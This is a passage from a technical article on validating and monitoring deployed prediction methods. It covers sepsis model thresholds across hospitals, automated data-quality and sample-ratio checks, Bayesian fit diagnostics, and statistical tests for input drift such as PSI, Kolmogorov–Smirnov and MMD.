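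The threshold column is the most important one for anyone who runs one method in many places. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, report that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught only 60% of cases, so 25 would catch fewer. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60%, so 25 would catch more but also raise more false alerts. With the same setting, one hospital would have a stricter alert policy than the other, and neither could tell from the scores alone.

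The scores differ partly because they aren't probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Tuning adds to the problem by giving each health system its own model, so a score of 30 may mean different things in Cleveland and Atlanta. Even within one health system, a single threshold may not suit all patients. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alerts was 9 over all visits but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

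A hospital can find its own threshold by running the model with its scores stored but hidden from staff until it has recorded enough sepsis cases. Even with 100 cases, an estimate that the model catches 60% of them has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and collecting 100 cases takes about 3,000 visits at the average sepsis rate in the four systems.

When the meta-analysis came out, Epic replied that most of the studies in it had tested first-generation models. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes a spokesperson who said that the current sepsis model has "built-in localization capabilities" and pointed to the validation in four health systems. The reply is fair about sepsis, since the pooled 0.65 describes only version 1. But in August 2025 more than 100 organizations still used version 1, while 95 used the new version. In the four-system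 study, large differences between sites also remained after tuning.

It is unclear how much tuning helps. All four systems had tuned their copies, so Wong and colleagues could not tell how the untuned model would have performed. Tuttle and colleagues ran the untuned model at three Boston-area hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned copies. The comparison is rough because Tuttle and colleagues scored patients somewhat differently.

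### What counts as a case, and what counts as a prediction

These AUROCs also depend on how the evaluators define sepsis. Dutta and colleagues scored one model on the same 198,494 visits under three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which the model was trained on (5,832 cases), 0.94 under the definition behind Medicare's quality measure (2,366 cases), and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition (3,881 cases). A hospital that switched definitions could therefore see its AUROC change by up to 0.09 with the same model and patients. All three definitions also rely partly on what clinicians order or measure, so alerts that change clinicians' behavior can change who counts as a case.

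The mix of patients matters even more. About two-thirds of those visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. These people are easy to rank below sicker patients, which raises the overall AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75.

Most of the figures so far are per patient. Evaluators take each patient's highest score before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if it never did. But staff see a new score every 15 minutes and want to know whether sepsis will follow soon. For the four health systems, judging each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours lowered the AUROC to between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct.

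Tuttle and colleagues found a much larger gap. The AUROC fell from 0.86 per patient to 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. They attribute the gap to the per-patient method, under which patients without sepsis have fewer chances to produce a false alert because their stays are shorter (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis). However, their per-prediction method is also a severe test. They calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, which excludes any accuracy the model gains from the fact that most sepsis appears early in a stay.

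No standard correction converts per-patient results into per-prediction results, or the reverse. In the Berlin data, the two AUROCs were about the same at first, but matching the lengths of stay of patients with and without sepsis raised the per-patient figure by 0.08. Evaluators have to set the outcome definition, the patients to include and the unit of scoring before they can compare sites.

### Why Sepsis Watch held up

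Sepsis Watch is a neural network that Duke University trained on its own patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used since 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it to 205,005 visits at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.83 to 0.94 in tests at Duke, so it did not fall in another state and a later period that included the Covid-19 pandemic.

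A shared threshold also worked better than it would have for Epic's model. At a threshold of 0.9, Sepsis Watch caught between 52% and 58% of cases at every site, as expected given that all four ran the same untuned model. But the share of alerts that were correct still varied, from 17% to 26%. If Summa had instead required 20% of alerts to be correct at every site, the model would have caught 76% of cases at the largest department and 27% at a small one where only 1% of visits involved sepsis. Each site therefore still has to choose a threshold, even if the model ranks patients equally well everywhere.

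Part of the contrast with Epic's model probably comes from how Valan and colleagues ran their test. They studied only emergency departments, included people who went home, and stopped after 36 hours. At Mass General Brigham, Epic's version 2 also did best in the emergency department, where its per-prediction AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Valan and colleagues defined sepsis much as Medicare does, and version 2 scored highest under Medicare's definition. Their study was also retrospective, and most of its authors worked at Duke.

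Some of the rest may come from what the models were trained to predict. Sepsis Watch was trained to predict a clinical definition of sepsis, while Epic's first version was trained to predict billing codes and doctors' reactions, which vary more between hospitals. But training on a clinical definition doesn't guarantee good results, since the network that did badly in Berlin was also trained on one.

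Four departments in one health system are also a small sample. Their results give a prediction interval of 0.77 to 0.98 for the AUROC at a new site, calculated on a scale that keeps values below 1. Results from the four health systems that tested Epic's version 2 give an interval of 0.62 to 0.97. These intervals overlap too much to show that Sepsis Watch keeps its accuracy better at new sites than the current Epic model does. Finding out would require running both models on the same patients at several unrelated hospitals, which Valan and colleagues could not do because they had no access to Epic's model.

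## Writing the analyst's checks into code

A hospital that has chosen its own threshold still can't assume that tonight's data will be sound. An analyst would check the data before trusting the result, and software can do some of these checks. It can check the data as they arrive, then the study design, the computation and the fit of the model. Someone has to set a limit for each check and decide what happens when a dataset fails it.

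### The data

The cheapest checks run before the model does. These rules would suit the clinic that predicts flu from fever:

| What to check | Rule | Fault that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Columns and types | Each record has a patient number, a time and a temperature, and the temperature is a number | A new device sends skin temperature in the same column |
| Units and range | Temperatures lie between 30 and 45 | One thermometer reads a degree too high |
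| Missing values | At least 95% of records have a temperature | The software fills the gaps with 37.0 |
| Duplicates | No patient number appears twice with the same time | The front desk registers one patient under two numbers |
| Freshness | The newest record is less than a day old | The clinic resends last week's readings with today's date |

The range rule would catch the thermometers that switched to Fahrenheit, because a healthy person's reading of 98 is far above the limit of 45. Unit errors are harder to catch when the ranges overlap. A person who weighs 68 kilograms weighs 150 pounds, and both numbers are believable in a column of kilograms.

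Large companies have too many tables to check each one by hand. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes a library built at Amazon in which engineers state what they expect of a table and the software counts the violations. In the paper's example, a video service checks its viewing logs before loading them. Every record needs a customer number, each viewing must start before it ends, and the priority must be "hi" or "lo". Another rule compares the number of new records with earlier batches and gives a warning at three standard deviations from the mean and an error at four. If batch sizes followed a bell curve, a daily feed would trigger a warning by chance about once a year and an error about once in 43 years.

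The library also suggests rules based on a sample of the data. If a column has no missing values, it suggests forbidding them, and if a column holds only a few distinct values, it suggests accepting only those. For numbers it can suggest the range found in the sample, which is often too tight. If the limits are the lowest and highest of 1,000 readings, another 1,000 readings from the same source have about a 75% chance of including a value outside them, because the highest and lowest of all 2,000 are each as likely to fall in the second batch as in the first. Schelter and colleagues have a person choose among the suggestions.

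*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) describes a system that is part of Google's machine-learning platform. Hundreds of product teams have used the system, which infers a schema from the training data and checks new records against it. The schema lists each column's type, whether it may be empty, and loose bounds on its values, such as no negative ages.

Such rules miss many faults. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, report that machine-learning systems at Meta still suffered from corrupted data despite having schema checks. Engineers had to tune an earlier tool's alert thresholds by hand, and eventually abandoned it. The tables had tens of thousands of columns, many closely correlated, so one bug could trigger many alerts. The replacement tool groups correlated columns and compares each day with several individual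 earlier days, so Monday's data can differ from Sunday's without triggering an alert.

Shankar and colleagues compared a new method with an earlier one, setting each to catch 90% of the days whose data went on to harm a model. The share of alerts that were correct was on average 2.1 times as high with the new method. But they tested only two systems for a month each, and one had just five to ten bad days, depending on the definition, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

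Wrong values are hardest to catch when they look right. Schelter and colleagues give the example of a red product whose color is listed as "blue". Their library partly addresses this by training a small model to predict one column from others, such as a customer's country from the postcode and city. The check fails if the model's precision falls below 99%, so a few wrong countries in a large table would still pass.

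### The design

Data can pass all these checks and still come from a broken experiment. An A/B testing platform has a planned size for each group. If the actual sizes differ from the plan by more than chance would explain, the experiment has a sample ratio mismatch.

Suppose a planned equal split of 100,000 users produces groups of 50,700 and 49,300. The chi-squared statistic takes the gap between each observed and expected count, squares it, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results:

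(50,700 − 50,000)² / 50,000 + (49,300 − 50,000)² / 50,000 = 9.8 + 9.8 = 19.6.

The p-value is about 0.00001, so a working platform would produce a split this uneven about once in 100,000 experiments. The percentages alone don't show this, because 507 and 493 users would give the same percentages but a statistic of 0.196 and a p-value of 0.66.

The 1,400 missing users are a problem mainly because missing users are rarely a random sample. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* (2020) describes a test on the news site MSN, where a team increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall because some users had clicked through the new display so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. When the team restored these users, the result reversed.

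*Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to these mismatches on Lukas Vermeer's website, gives an opposite example. The old page had 9,463 recorded users and 235 conversions, such as purchases, while the new one had 7,681 users and 193 conversions, an apparent 1.2% improvement in the conversion rate. But the new page took about five seconds longer to load, and some users were missing from its records. If the 1,782 fewer users were people who gave up waiting and did not convert, the new page had lowered the conversion rate by 18%.

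Microsoft's platform hides an experiment's results until it has passed the sample ratio test. Spotify's *What is a Sample Ratio Mismatch?* (2026) describes a milder policy of showing a warning beside the results. Hiding the results seems safer, because a team that has already seen a favorable number has a reason to explain the mismatch away.

Microsoft flags a mismatch when the p-value is below 0.0005, and Spotify typically uses 0.001. A strict cutoff makes sense when there are many tests. Spotify runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, and if all of them were sound, a cutoff of 0.05 would still flag about 500, compared with about 10 at 0.001. Spotify instead justifies its cutoff by saying that a missed fault leads to a biased decision while a false alarm only wastes time, but that is a reason for a looser cutoff.

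eBay had this problem with a related check, which tests whether its randomizer spreads users evenly over 100 buckets. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, found that a chi-squared test flagged 31 of 306 experiments that had no fault. They switched to a measure called the population stability index. The version eBay adopted flagged none of the 306 and caught all 33 faults that they planted in another set. For small imbalances, however, this index is almost the same as the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of users, and eBay's setting amounts to raising the chi-squared cutoff by half. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the stricter cutoff.

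Mismatches are common even at companies that run many experiments. Microsoft found them in about 6% of its tests, according to a 2019 study by Fabijan and colleagues. Microsoft's cutoff would flag only 0.05% of sound tests by chance, so nearly all of the flagged tests probably had a real fault. At LinkedIn, the figure used to be about 10% for tests that count only users who meet some condition, such as visiting the checkout page. sysdesign-wiki's *Experimentation Platform at Zalando* (2021), a summary of the fashion retailer's own account, reports mismatches in at least 20% of Zalando's past tests.

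*Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends repeating the ratio test when the platform assigns users, when their devices load the experiment's settings, and when they reach the feature under test. The first stage at which the test fails shows where users went missing. A platform that keeps checking while users arrive also needs an anytime-valid test, which keeps the false-alarm rate within its set limit however often the platform checks. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides such a test for comparing group sizes.

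Passing the test doesn't prove the groups are comparable. At Microsoft's cutoff, a gap of 1,000 users among 100,000 would pass. A fault that removed equal numbers of heavy users from one group and light users from the other would leave no gap.

### The computation

Software can also return a wrong answer without an error message. This is a particular danger for Bayesian models, which programs such as Stan usually fit by taking random steps through the possible parameter values. Each sequence of steps is a chain, and the values it visits are draws from the posterior. Three diagnostics test whether the draws are usable.

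R-hat compares several chains, usually four, that start in different places. If W is the average variance within a chain, V is the variance of the chains' means, and N is the number of draws in each, the basic version is

R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + V/W).

When the chains agree, R-hat is close to 1. A common limit is 1.01, which R-hat exceeds when the standard deviation of the chains' means is more than about a seventh of the spread within a chain. In the rat experiment, R-hat would flag the fit whose runs disagreed. But it can miss a problem when the posterior has two separate peaks and each chain gets stuck on one of them at random. With four chains, there is a one-in-eight chance that all of them land on the same peak, and the fit then passes even though no chain has explored the other peak.

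Each draw resembles the one before it, so the effective sample size counts how many independent draws would give equally precise estimates. If the correlation between draws is 0.9 at one step and shrinks by the same factor at each further step, 4,000 draws are equivalent to about 210 independent ones. A common minimum is 400, which keeps the random error in a posterior mean to about 5% of the posterior's standard deviation. The ends of a 95% interval depend on rarer draws, so they may still be unreliable and need a separate check.

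Divergent transitions are a warning from Stan's main algorithm, which moves through the parameter values like a ball rolling over a curved surface. The program calculates the path in short, straight steps. Where the surface bends sharply, these steps can be too long, and the calculated path ends up far from the true one. The chains then tend to miss that region, which biases the estimates. The usual limit is zero divergences. Smaller steps often remove them, as does writing the model in a different but equivalent form. However, if no chain comes near the difficult region, no divergences occur there, so the check can pass even though the chains have missed it.

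A production system can respond to a failure by running the chains for longer or from better starting points. Gelman and colleagues suggest starting from the estimates of a simpler model. This can make a difficult fit succeed, but if all four chains start at the same point, they are more likely to get stuck on the same peak, which R-hat cannot detect.

### The fit

All three diagnostics can look fine even when the model is wrong, so the software next checks whether the model could have produced the data. It simulates many datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one.

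Suppose a model uses a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, for the clinic's daily number of visits, and the estimated mean is 20. In simulations of 100 days, the variance of the counts would usually fall between about 15 and 26. If the variance of the real counts is 60, perhaps because outbreaks bring patients in bunches, the model's range for how many staff the clinic needs will be far too narrow. Comparing the simulated and real means would not reveal this, because the model's mean comes from the same data.

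A common rule flags a model when a summary of the real data falls outside the middle 95% of the simulations. With enough data, this rule flags nearly every model, because no model is exactly right. Gelman and colleagues prefer to look at graphs of real and simulated data, but that requires a person. An unattended system can instead flag misfits above a set size, such as a real variance more than 1.5 times the simulated one. Gelman and colleagues also warn against a procedure that keeps expanding a model until it fits, because it rules out data patterns that are unlikely but legitimate.

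Simulation can also expose a bad default before the model is fitted to data. *Bayesian workflow* (2020) shows that in a logistic regression, the same prior on each coefficient implies more extreme predictions as the number of inputs grows. With a standard normal prior on every coefficient and independent inputs with a standard deviation of 1, the share of simulated probabilities below 1% or above 99% rises from about 1% with two inputs to about half with 50. An analyst would choose a new prior for the 50 inputs, but a script that handles both cases needs a rule for choosing one.

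The last check compares the answer with a simple baseline. The software might send a sales forecast to a person for review if it is more than double the average of the last four weeks. For an estimated treatment effect, it could report the unadjusted difference between the groups and flag the result if the two estimates have opposite signs. A large gap isn't necessarily an error, since adjusting for age, for example, is supposed to change the estimate when one group is older. The model and the baseline can also agree when both are wrong, as when the file lists every sale twice and both forecasts are too high.

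### When a check fails

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, defines fully automated monitoring as detecting problems and raising alerts without human help. The definition doesn't cover what the system does with its answer after it detects a problem. It can withhold the answer, widen the stated uncertainty, send the case to a person, or use a fallback, such as a simpler rule or an earlier version of the model.

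Refusing makes sense when the data are wrong in an unknown way, as with a sample ratio mismatch, but it also has drawbacks. At Meta, a failed data check can stop a newly trained model from replacing the old one, so each false alarm leaves an increasingly outdated model in use.

Widening the uncertainty works only if someone can say how wrong the answer might be. For missing users, Vermeer's guide suggests calculating the result twice, once assuming that none of them converted and once assuming that all of them did. For the slow page, this gives a range from an 18% fall in the conversion rate to a 740% rise. The guide says such ranges are often too wide to be useful.

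A fallback needs testing on the cases that will reach it. If a patient's temperature is missing, the flu clinic could fall back on its overall flu rate of 10%. But if nurses skip the thermometer when a patient is obviously very ill, patients with missing temperatures will have flu more often than that. Sending these cases to a nurse would be better, as long as there are few enough for her to look at each one.

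Refusals can also bias the answers that remain. Suppose a health agency estimates the flu rate at 100 clinics of equal size, of which 80 are urban with a rate of 10% and 20 are rural with a rate of 30%. The true average is 14%. The system refuses any clinic with too many missing values, which removes 4 urban clinics and 12 rural ones:

| | Clinics | Refused | Remaining | Flu rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
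| Urban | 80 | 4 | 76 | 10% |
| Rural | 20 | 12 | 8 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 16 | 84 | 14% before refusals, 11.9% after |

The remaining estimates are all correct, but their average is too low. The system refused 16% of clinics overall, but 5% of urban clinics and 60% of rural ones, so the agency should track refusals by group.

The agency can recover the 14% by giving the eight remaining rural clinics the weight of all 20, if those eight resemble the 12 it refused. If those 12 sent incomplete records because they were overwhelmed with flu patients, the corrected average will still be too low. Similarly, Spotify advises against reweighting after a sample ratio mismatch because it requires knowing why the users are missing.

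Refusing to report an estimate because of its value is more dangerous. In the air-pollution example, a rule that coefficients must be positive would have flagged eight of the 39 other cities. If pollution had no effect anywhere and the system discarded every negative estimate, the remaining estimates would average about 0.8 standard errors above zero, which could look like good evidence of harm. A surprising estimate is a reason to investigate, but it should stay in the results unless the investigation finds a fault.

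### Judgments that resist coding

Some errors would pass all of these checks. The reader who uploaded a table with case numbers in the last column got a full report on predicting them. Case numbers have no gaps or duplicates, and a model may predict them well if they follow the order in which people joined the study. Checks that use only the table can't detect that nobody would want to predict a case number.

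Choosing what to measure is a similar problem. Gelman and colleagues mention body measurements that vary during the day, which staff take at different times for different people. If one clinic takes temperatures in the morning and another in the evening, both clinics' data can be complete and plausible but not comparable. A programmer can add a check for the time of day, but only after someone realizes that it matters.

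## Detecting changes in the incoming data

A change in the time of day when temperatures are measured can also show up in the readings, even if no one foresaw it. People are a few tenths of a degree warmer in the evening than in the morning. If a clinic moved its measurements to the evening, every reading would still pass the range rule, but the readings as a group would be higher. Software can detect this by comparing a batch of new inputs with the reference data and raising an alarm when the two differ too much. The comparison doesn't need outcomes, so it can run on the day the data arrive.

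### Choosing what to compare

Someone has to choose a reference period and a window, the stretch of new data that the software tests at one time. The reference can stay fixed, usually as the data used to validate the method, or it can move, so that the software compares each week with the week before.

A moving reference, such as the previous week's data, misses slow drift. Suppose a clinic sees 500 patients a week, whose ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, and their average age rises by 0.1 years a week. By chance alone, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard deviation of about 1.3 years, which hides the rise. After two years the average patient is 10 years older than in the validation data, and a comparison with a fixed reference would have shown this long before. But a fixed reference from one summer would set off alarms every winter, so it should cover a whole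 year or come from the same season as the new data.

The reference also has to be sampled in the same way as the new data. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tried five tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. They compared the first rows of a reference table with 50 consecutive blocks of the main table. With default settings, three of the tests raised an alarm on at least 98% of the blocks that the researchers had not altered. They traced one test's failure to columns that resemble ID numbers. These differ between any two stretches of a table, so the test flagged every block.

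A longer window detects smaller changes but takes longer to fill. If 18% of patients normally have a fever and the clinic sees 20 patients a day, a five-day window of 100 patients gives an even chance of detecting a change of 7.5 percentage points. An even chance of detecting a change of 1.9 points takes 1,600 patients, or 80 days. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. When the researchers artificially increased the proportion of male patients, their test detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images, but with 500 images it detected none of the increases they tried. Collecting 4,000 chest X-rays takes a large provider days but may take a small one months.

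### Testing one variable at a time

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether new loan applicants resemble the people on whom they built a scoring model. The software divides a variable into B bins. If qⱼ is the share of the reference data in bin j and pⱼ is the share of the new batch, then

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

The index is zero when all the shares match. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces its usual thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring. A value below 0.1 required no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 had to be investigated, and a higher value meant the model might need to be rebuilt. Some tools now use 0.2 as the upper threshold. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, for example, calls a difference of that size severe. In the flu clinic, the extra referrals raised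 the share of patients with a fever from 18% to 36%. The PSI for that change is 0.125 + 0.045 = 0.17, so this doubling does not reach the 0.2 threshold.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't need bins. For each value x, it takes the share of records at or below x in each dataset, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|.

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares new records with reference records using D, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 30% of reference patients and 45% of new ones are under 40, and the gap is no larger at any other age, then D = 0.15. If the distribution has not changed, D exceeds 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) about 5% of the time, where n is the number of new records and m the number of reference records. For 200 new patients and a very large reference set, that limit is 0.096, so the test would flag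 the change in ages. The test only works on values with a natural order, so it can't be used for a variable such as whether a customer applied online, by phone or at a branch.

With large batches, significance tests flag changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose share of male customers goes from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is 0.15%, so the test would reject stability, although hardly any bank would care. The PSI for the same change is only 0.0001. A fixed PSI threshold avoids this problem but has the opposite one on small batches.

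### Why a PSI threshold of 0.2 fails on small batches

Even if nothing has changed, a batch will differ from the reference by chance. When pⱼ is close to qⱼ, ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) is approximately (pⱼ − qⱼ)/qⱼ, so

PSI ≈ Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² / qⱼ.

Multiplied by n, this is the chi-squared statistic from the sample ratio test. With B bins and no change, it follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The reference is also a sample, of m records, and adds its own chance variation. The result is

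PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom.

du Pisanie and colleagues credit Bilal Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo with showing that a rescaled PSI follows a chi-squared distribution. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that people used the standard thresholds without considering how often they would give a wrong answer.

This chi-squared distribution has a mean of B − 1. With 10 bins, a very large reference and a batch of 50, the average PSI is 9/50 = 0.18 when nothing has changed. It exceeds 0.2 whenever the chi-squared variable exceeds 10, which happens 35% of the time. A monitor tracking 14 independent variables would raise at least one alarm on 1 − 0.65¹⁴, or 99.8%, of days. With a batch of 200, the chi-squared variable would have to exceed 40 for the PSI to exceed 0.2, which has a chance of about one in 130,000 per variable.

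*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured the number of false alarms. The study drew 30 daily batches at random from a dataset with 14 variables and about 30,000 people, so any alarm was false, and counted the days on which PSI exceeded 0.2.

| Batch size | Average PSI with no change | Chance that one variable exceeds 0.2 | Expected alarm days out of 30 | Alarm days in Singh's experiment |
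|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 35% | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.8% | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.04% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.0008% | less than 0.01 | 1.6 |

In both the experiment and the formula, small batches cause constant false alarms and large ones do not. At intermediate batch sizes, Singh counted far more alarms than the formula predicts, partly because the formula is an approximation. In simulations with 10 equal bins and batches of 100, Potgieter and colleagues found that PSI reached 0.25 in 0.86% of cases, compared with 0.3% from the formula. But even if the true chance of PSI exceeding 0.2 were three times the 1.8% in the table, Singh should have seen about 16 alarm days at a batch size of 100, and he saw 29.

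Empty bins may explain the rest. If a bin holds 5% of the reference data, a batch of 50 will leave it empty about 8% of the time. PSI is then infinite, so software commonly replaces the zero with a small number. If that number is 0.0001, this one bin adds 0.31 to the index, which is enough to set off an alarm. Singh doesn't say how he treated empty bins, but census-type data like his have many rare categories. His alarms stop at a batch size of about 200, but he used only one dataset and five random seeds, so that figure may not apply to other data.

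With a fixed number of bins and no real change in the data, the population stability index (PSI) shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. Minitab states that PSI tends to increase with sample size and that larger thresholds may therefore be appropriate, which is misleading in this case.

It is better to calculate a threshold for each batch size. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simulation that draws many batches of the right size from the reference proportions, computes the PSI of each, and takes a high percentile as the threshold. With false alarms limited to about 5% of days across 14 variables, the chi-squared formula gives thresholds of 0.49 for batches of 50, 0.12 for 200 and 0.0025 for 10,000.

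The last of these would flag trivial changes. Potgieter and colleagues instead test whether any category has moved by more than a tolerable amount, but the amount they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 customers in 20 equal categories, their method begins to warn at a shift of around 15 customers in a category of 500, or 3%. With a million customers, the same setting would warn at a shift of only about 0.3%. A bank could instead issue a warning only when the PSI exceeds both what chance would produce and a size somebody has decided is important.

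### Testing all variables together

Tests on single variables miss changes in how the variables are related. Suppose that in the reference data, 20% of patients have a fever and the same 20% have a cough. If 20% later have a fever and a different 20% have a cough, neither PSI nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will detect the change, because the percentage with each symptom is the same as before.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a similarity k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones; σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. The statistic is

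MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the new data − 2 × average k between the two.

If the two datasets come from the same distribution, a new record resembles a reference record about as much as it resembles another new one, and the result is close to zero. A permutation test, like the one used for brain scans, gives the p-value.

In the classifier test, the software trains a classifier on half the records to tell new data from reference data, then tests it on the other half. Yao and Domke used the same idea to check Bayesian software. If there are equal numbers of new and reference records and the data have not changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. If it gets 113 or more of 200 test records right, the p-value is below 5%. The classifier also shows which new records look least like the reference data.

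In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early comparison of these methods on small images. They added noise, rotated the images or removed some images of one class, and counted how many of the changes each method detected. To their surprise, testing variables separately, with a strict correction for the number of tests, worked about as well as testing them jointly. The best method applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the class probabilities from an existing image classifier. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 images and 70% with 1,000. The same test on raw pixels detected 36% and 54%, and the classifier test detected 21% and 51%.

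Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this work and got detection rates that differed from the originals by three to five percentage points on average. But the ranking of the methods changes with the data. When Singh gradually increased one variable, age, by 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift, PSI on 84%, the classifier test on 46% and MMD on none. MMD may have missed the change because it depends on the distance between whole records, so a column with large numbers, such as income in dollars, can hide a change in age unless someone rescales the columns first.

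Singh's comparison of corrected and uncorrected tests is unreliable. He gives the corrected significance level for 14 variables as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036. He also writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the numbers in his tables are the same with and without it. One MMD test a day at the 5% level should give an average of 1.5 false-alarm days in 30. Singh's supposedly uncorrected MMD test averaged 0.18, close to the 0.21 expected at a level of 0.007, so he probably ran both versions at the stricter level.

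At Trendyol, by contrast, a fast approximation to MMD did best. Pullu and colleagues set its threshold using blocks they had left unchanged. When they made large changes to other blocks, it flagged 80% of the changed blocks and 3% of the unchanged ones. The 3% somewhat understates the false-alarm rate because it includes some of the blocks used to set the threshold. The ordinary MMD test, with its default threshold, flagged 98% of unchanged blocks in the same table. A company choosing a monitor should therefore first run it on its own data from a period when nothing important changed.

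### From a change to an error

Naveed and colleagues describe measuring input drift as a common substitute for measuring performance when outcomes are unavailable. This substitution assumes that larger changes in the inputs lead to more errors, which need not be true.

Suppose a software company predicts which customers will renew their subscriptions. In the reference data, half the customers used the product last month. Of those, 90% renewed, compared with 10% of the others. The method predicts that active customers will renew and inactive ones won't, so it is wrong for 10% of each group.

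| Situation | Customers recorded as active | PSI | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| A campaign makes more customers active | 90% | 0.88 | 10% |
| An update swaps the codes for active and inactive | 50% | 0 | 90% |

The campaign raises PSI to more than four times the usual threshold, but the error rate stays the same as long as the newly active customers renew as often as the old ones. The swapped codes reverse the relation between recorded activity and renewal while leaving the share of "active" customers at 50%. No test on this variable could detect the swap, however large the batch. Monitoring the predictions would not reveal it either, because the method would still predict renewal for half the customers. If the company also recorded the number of logins, a joint test of the two variables could detect that "active" customers had stopped logging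 in. But if the customers' behaviour had changed, so that active ones now left and inactive ones stayed, no test on the inputs would help.

The second virus at the flu clinic was a milder case of this. In another example, from *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), new clinical guidelines can change the diagnosis for patients whose recorded features are the same as before.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises a model's risk, meaning its expected loss, too far above its earlier level. When the flu clinic received more patients with a fever, the method's probabilities remained correct. But flu is harder to predict in patients with a fever, who have a 50% chance of having it, than in those without, so the average squared error rose from 0.055 to 0.098. The shift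 could count as harmful by this definition, although refitting the method to the same inputs would not reduce the error.

Harmless changes are easy to find in real data. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate. They also found a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had long treated both sets as random samples. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which was also harmless.

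Kore and colleagues detected the arrival of Covid-19 in the Ontario X-rays, with some delay, while the model's AUROC stayed about the same. But that AUROC was an average over 14 conditions and could hide a decline in one of them. When the researchers simulated other changes in the patients, the scores for individual conditions moved more than the averages.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed changes that could not do any harm. The X-ray classifiers they studied turn each image into 1,024 numbers and calculate predictions from weighted sums of these numbers. The researchers altered the numbers so that the alterations cancelled out in every sum, which left the predictions unchanged. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six alterations, while a monitor of the predictions raised no alarms.

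They also altered the images in 30 ways, for example by blurring them. Several measures based on the predictions usefully forecast how much the squared error would rise, while those based on the internal numbers did no better than guessing the average rise. For the loss of AUROC, however, a measure based on the internal numbers ranked best, so the choice of monitor depends on which kind of error matters. Both classifiers had done poorly on these X-rays even before the alterations, so it is uncertain whether the ranking would hold for a good classifier.

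Pullu and colleagues tested the reverse situation, using five families of simulated data in which the relation between inputs and outcome changed but the inputs were meant to stay the same. Tests on single inputs detected nothing in four of the families, and detected the change in the fifth only because of a flaw in the simulated data. The joint tests detected the changes in all five, but only because the researchers had included the outcome in each record. Their experiment at Trendyol also included an artificial outcome in each record, so its 80% detection rate doesn't show how well a monitor of inputs alone would do.

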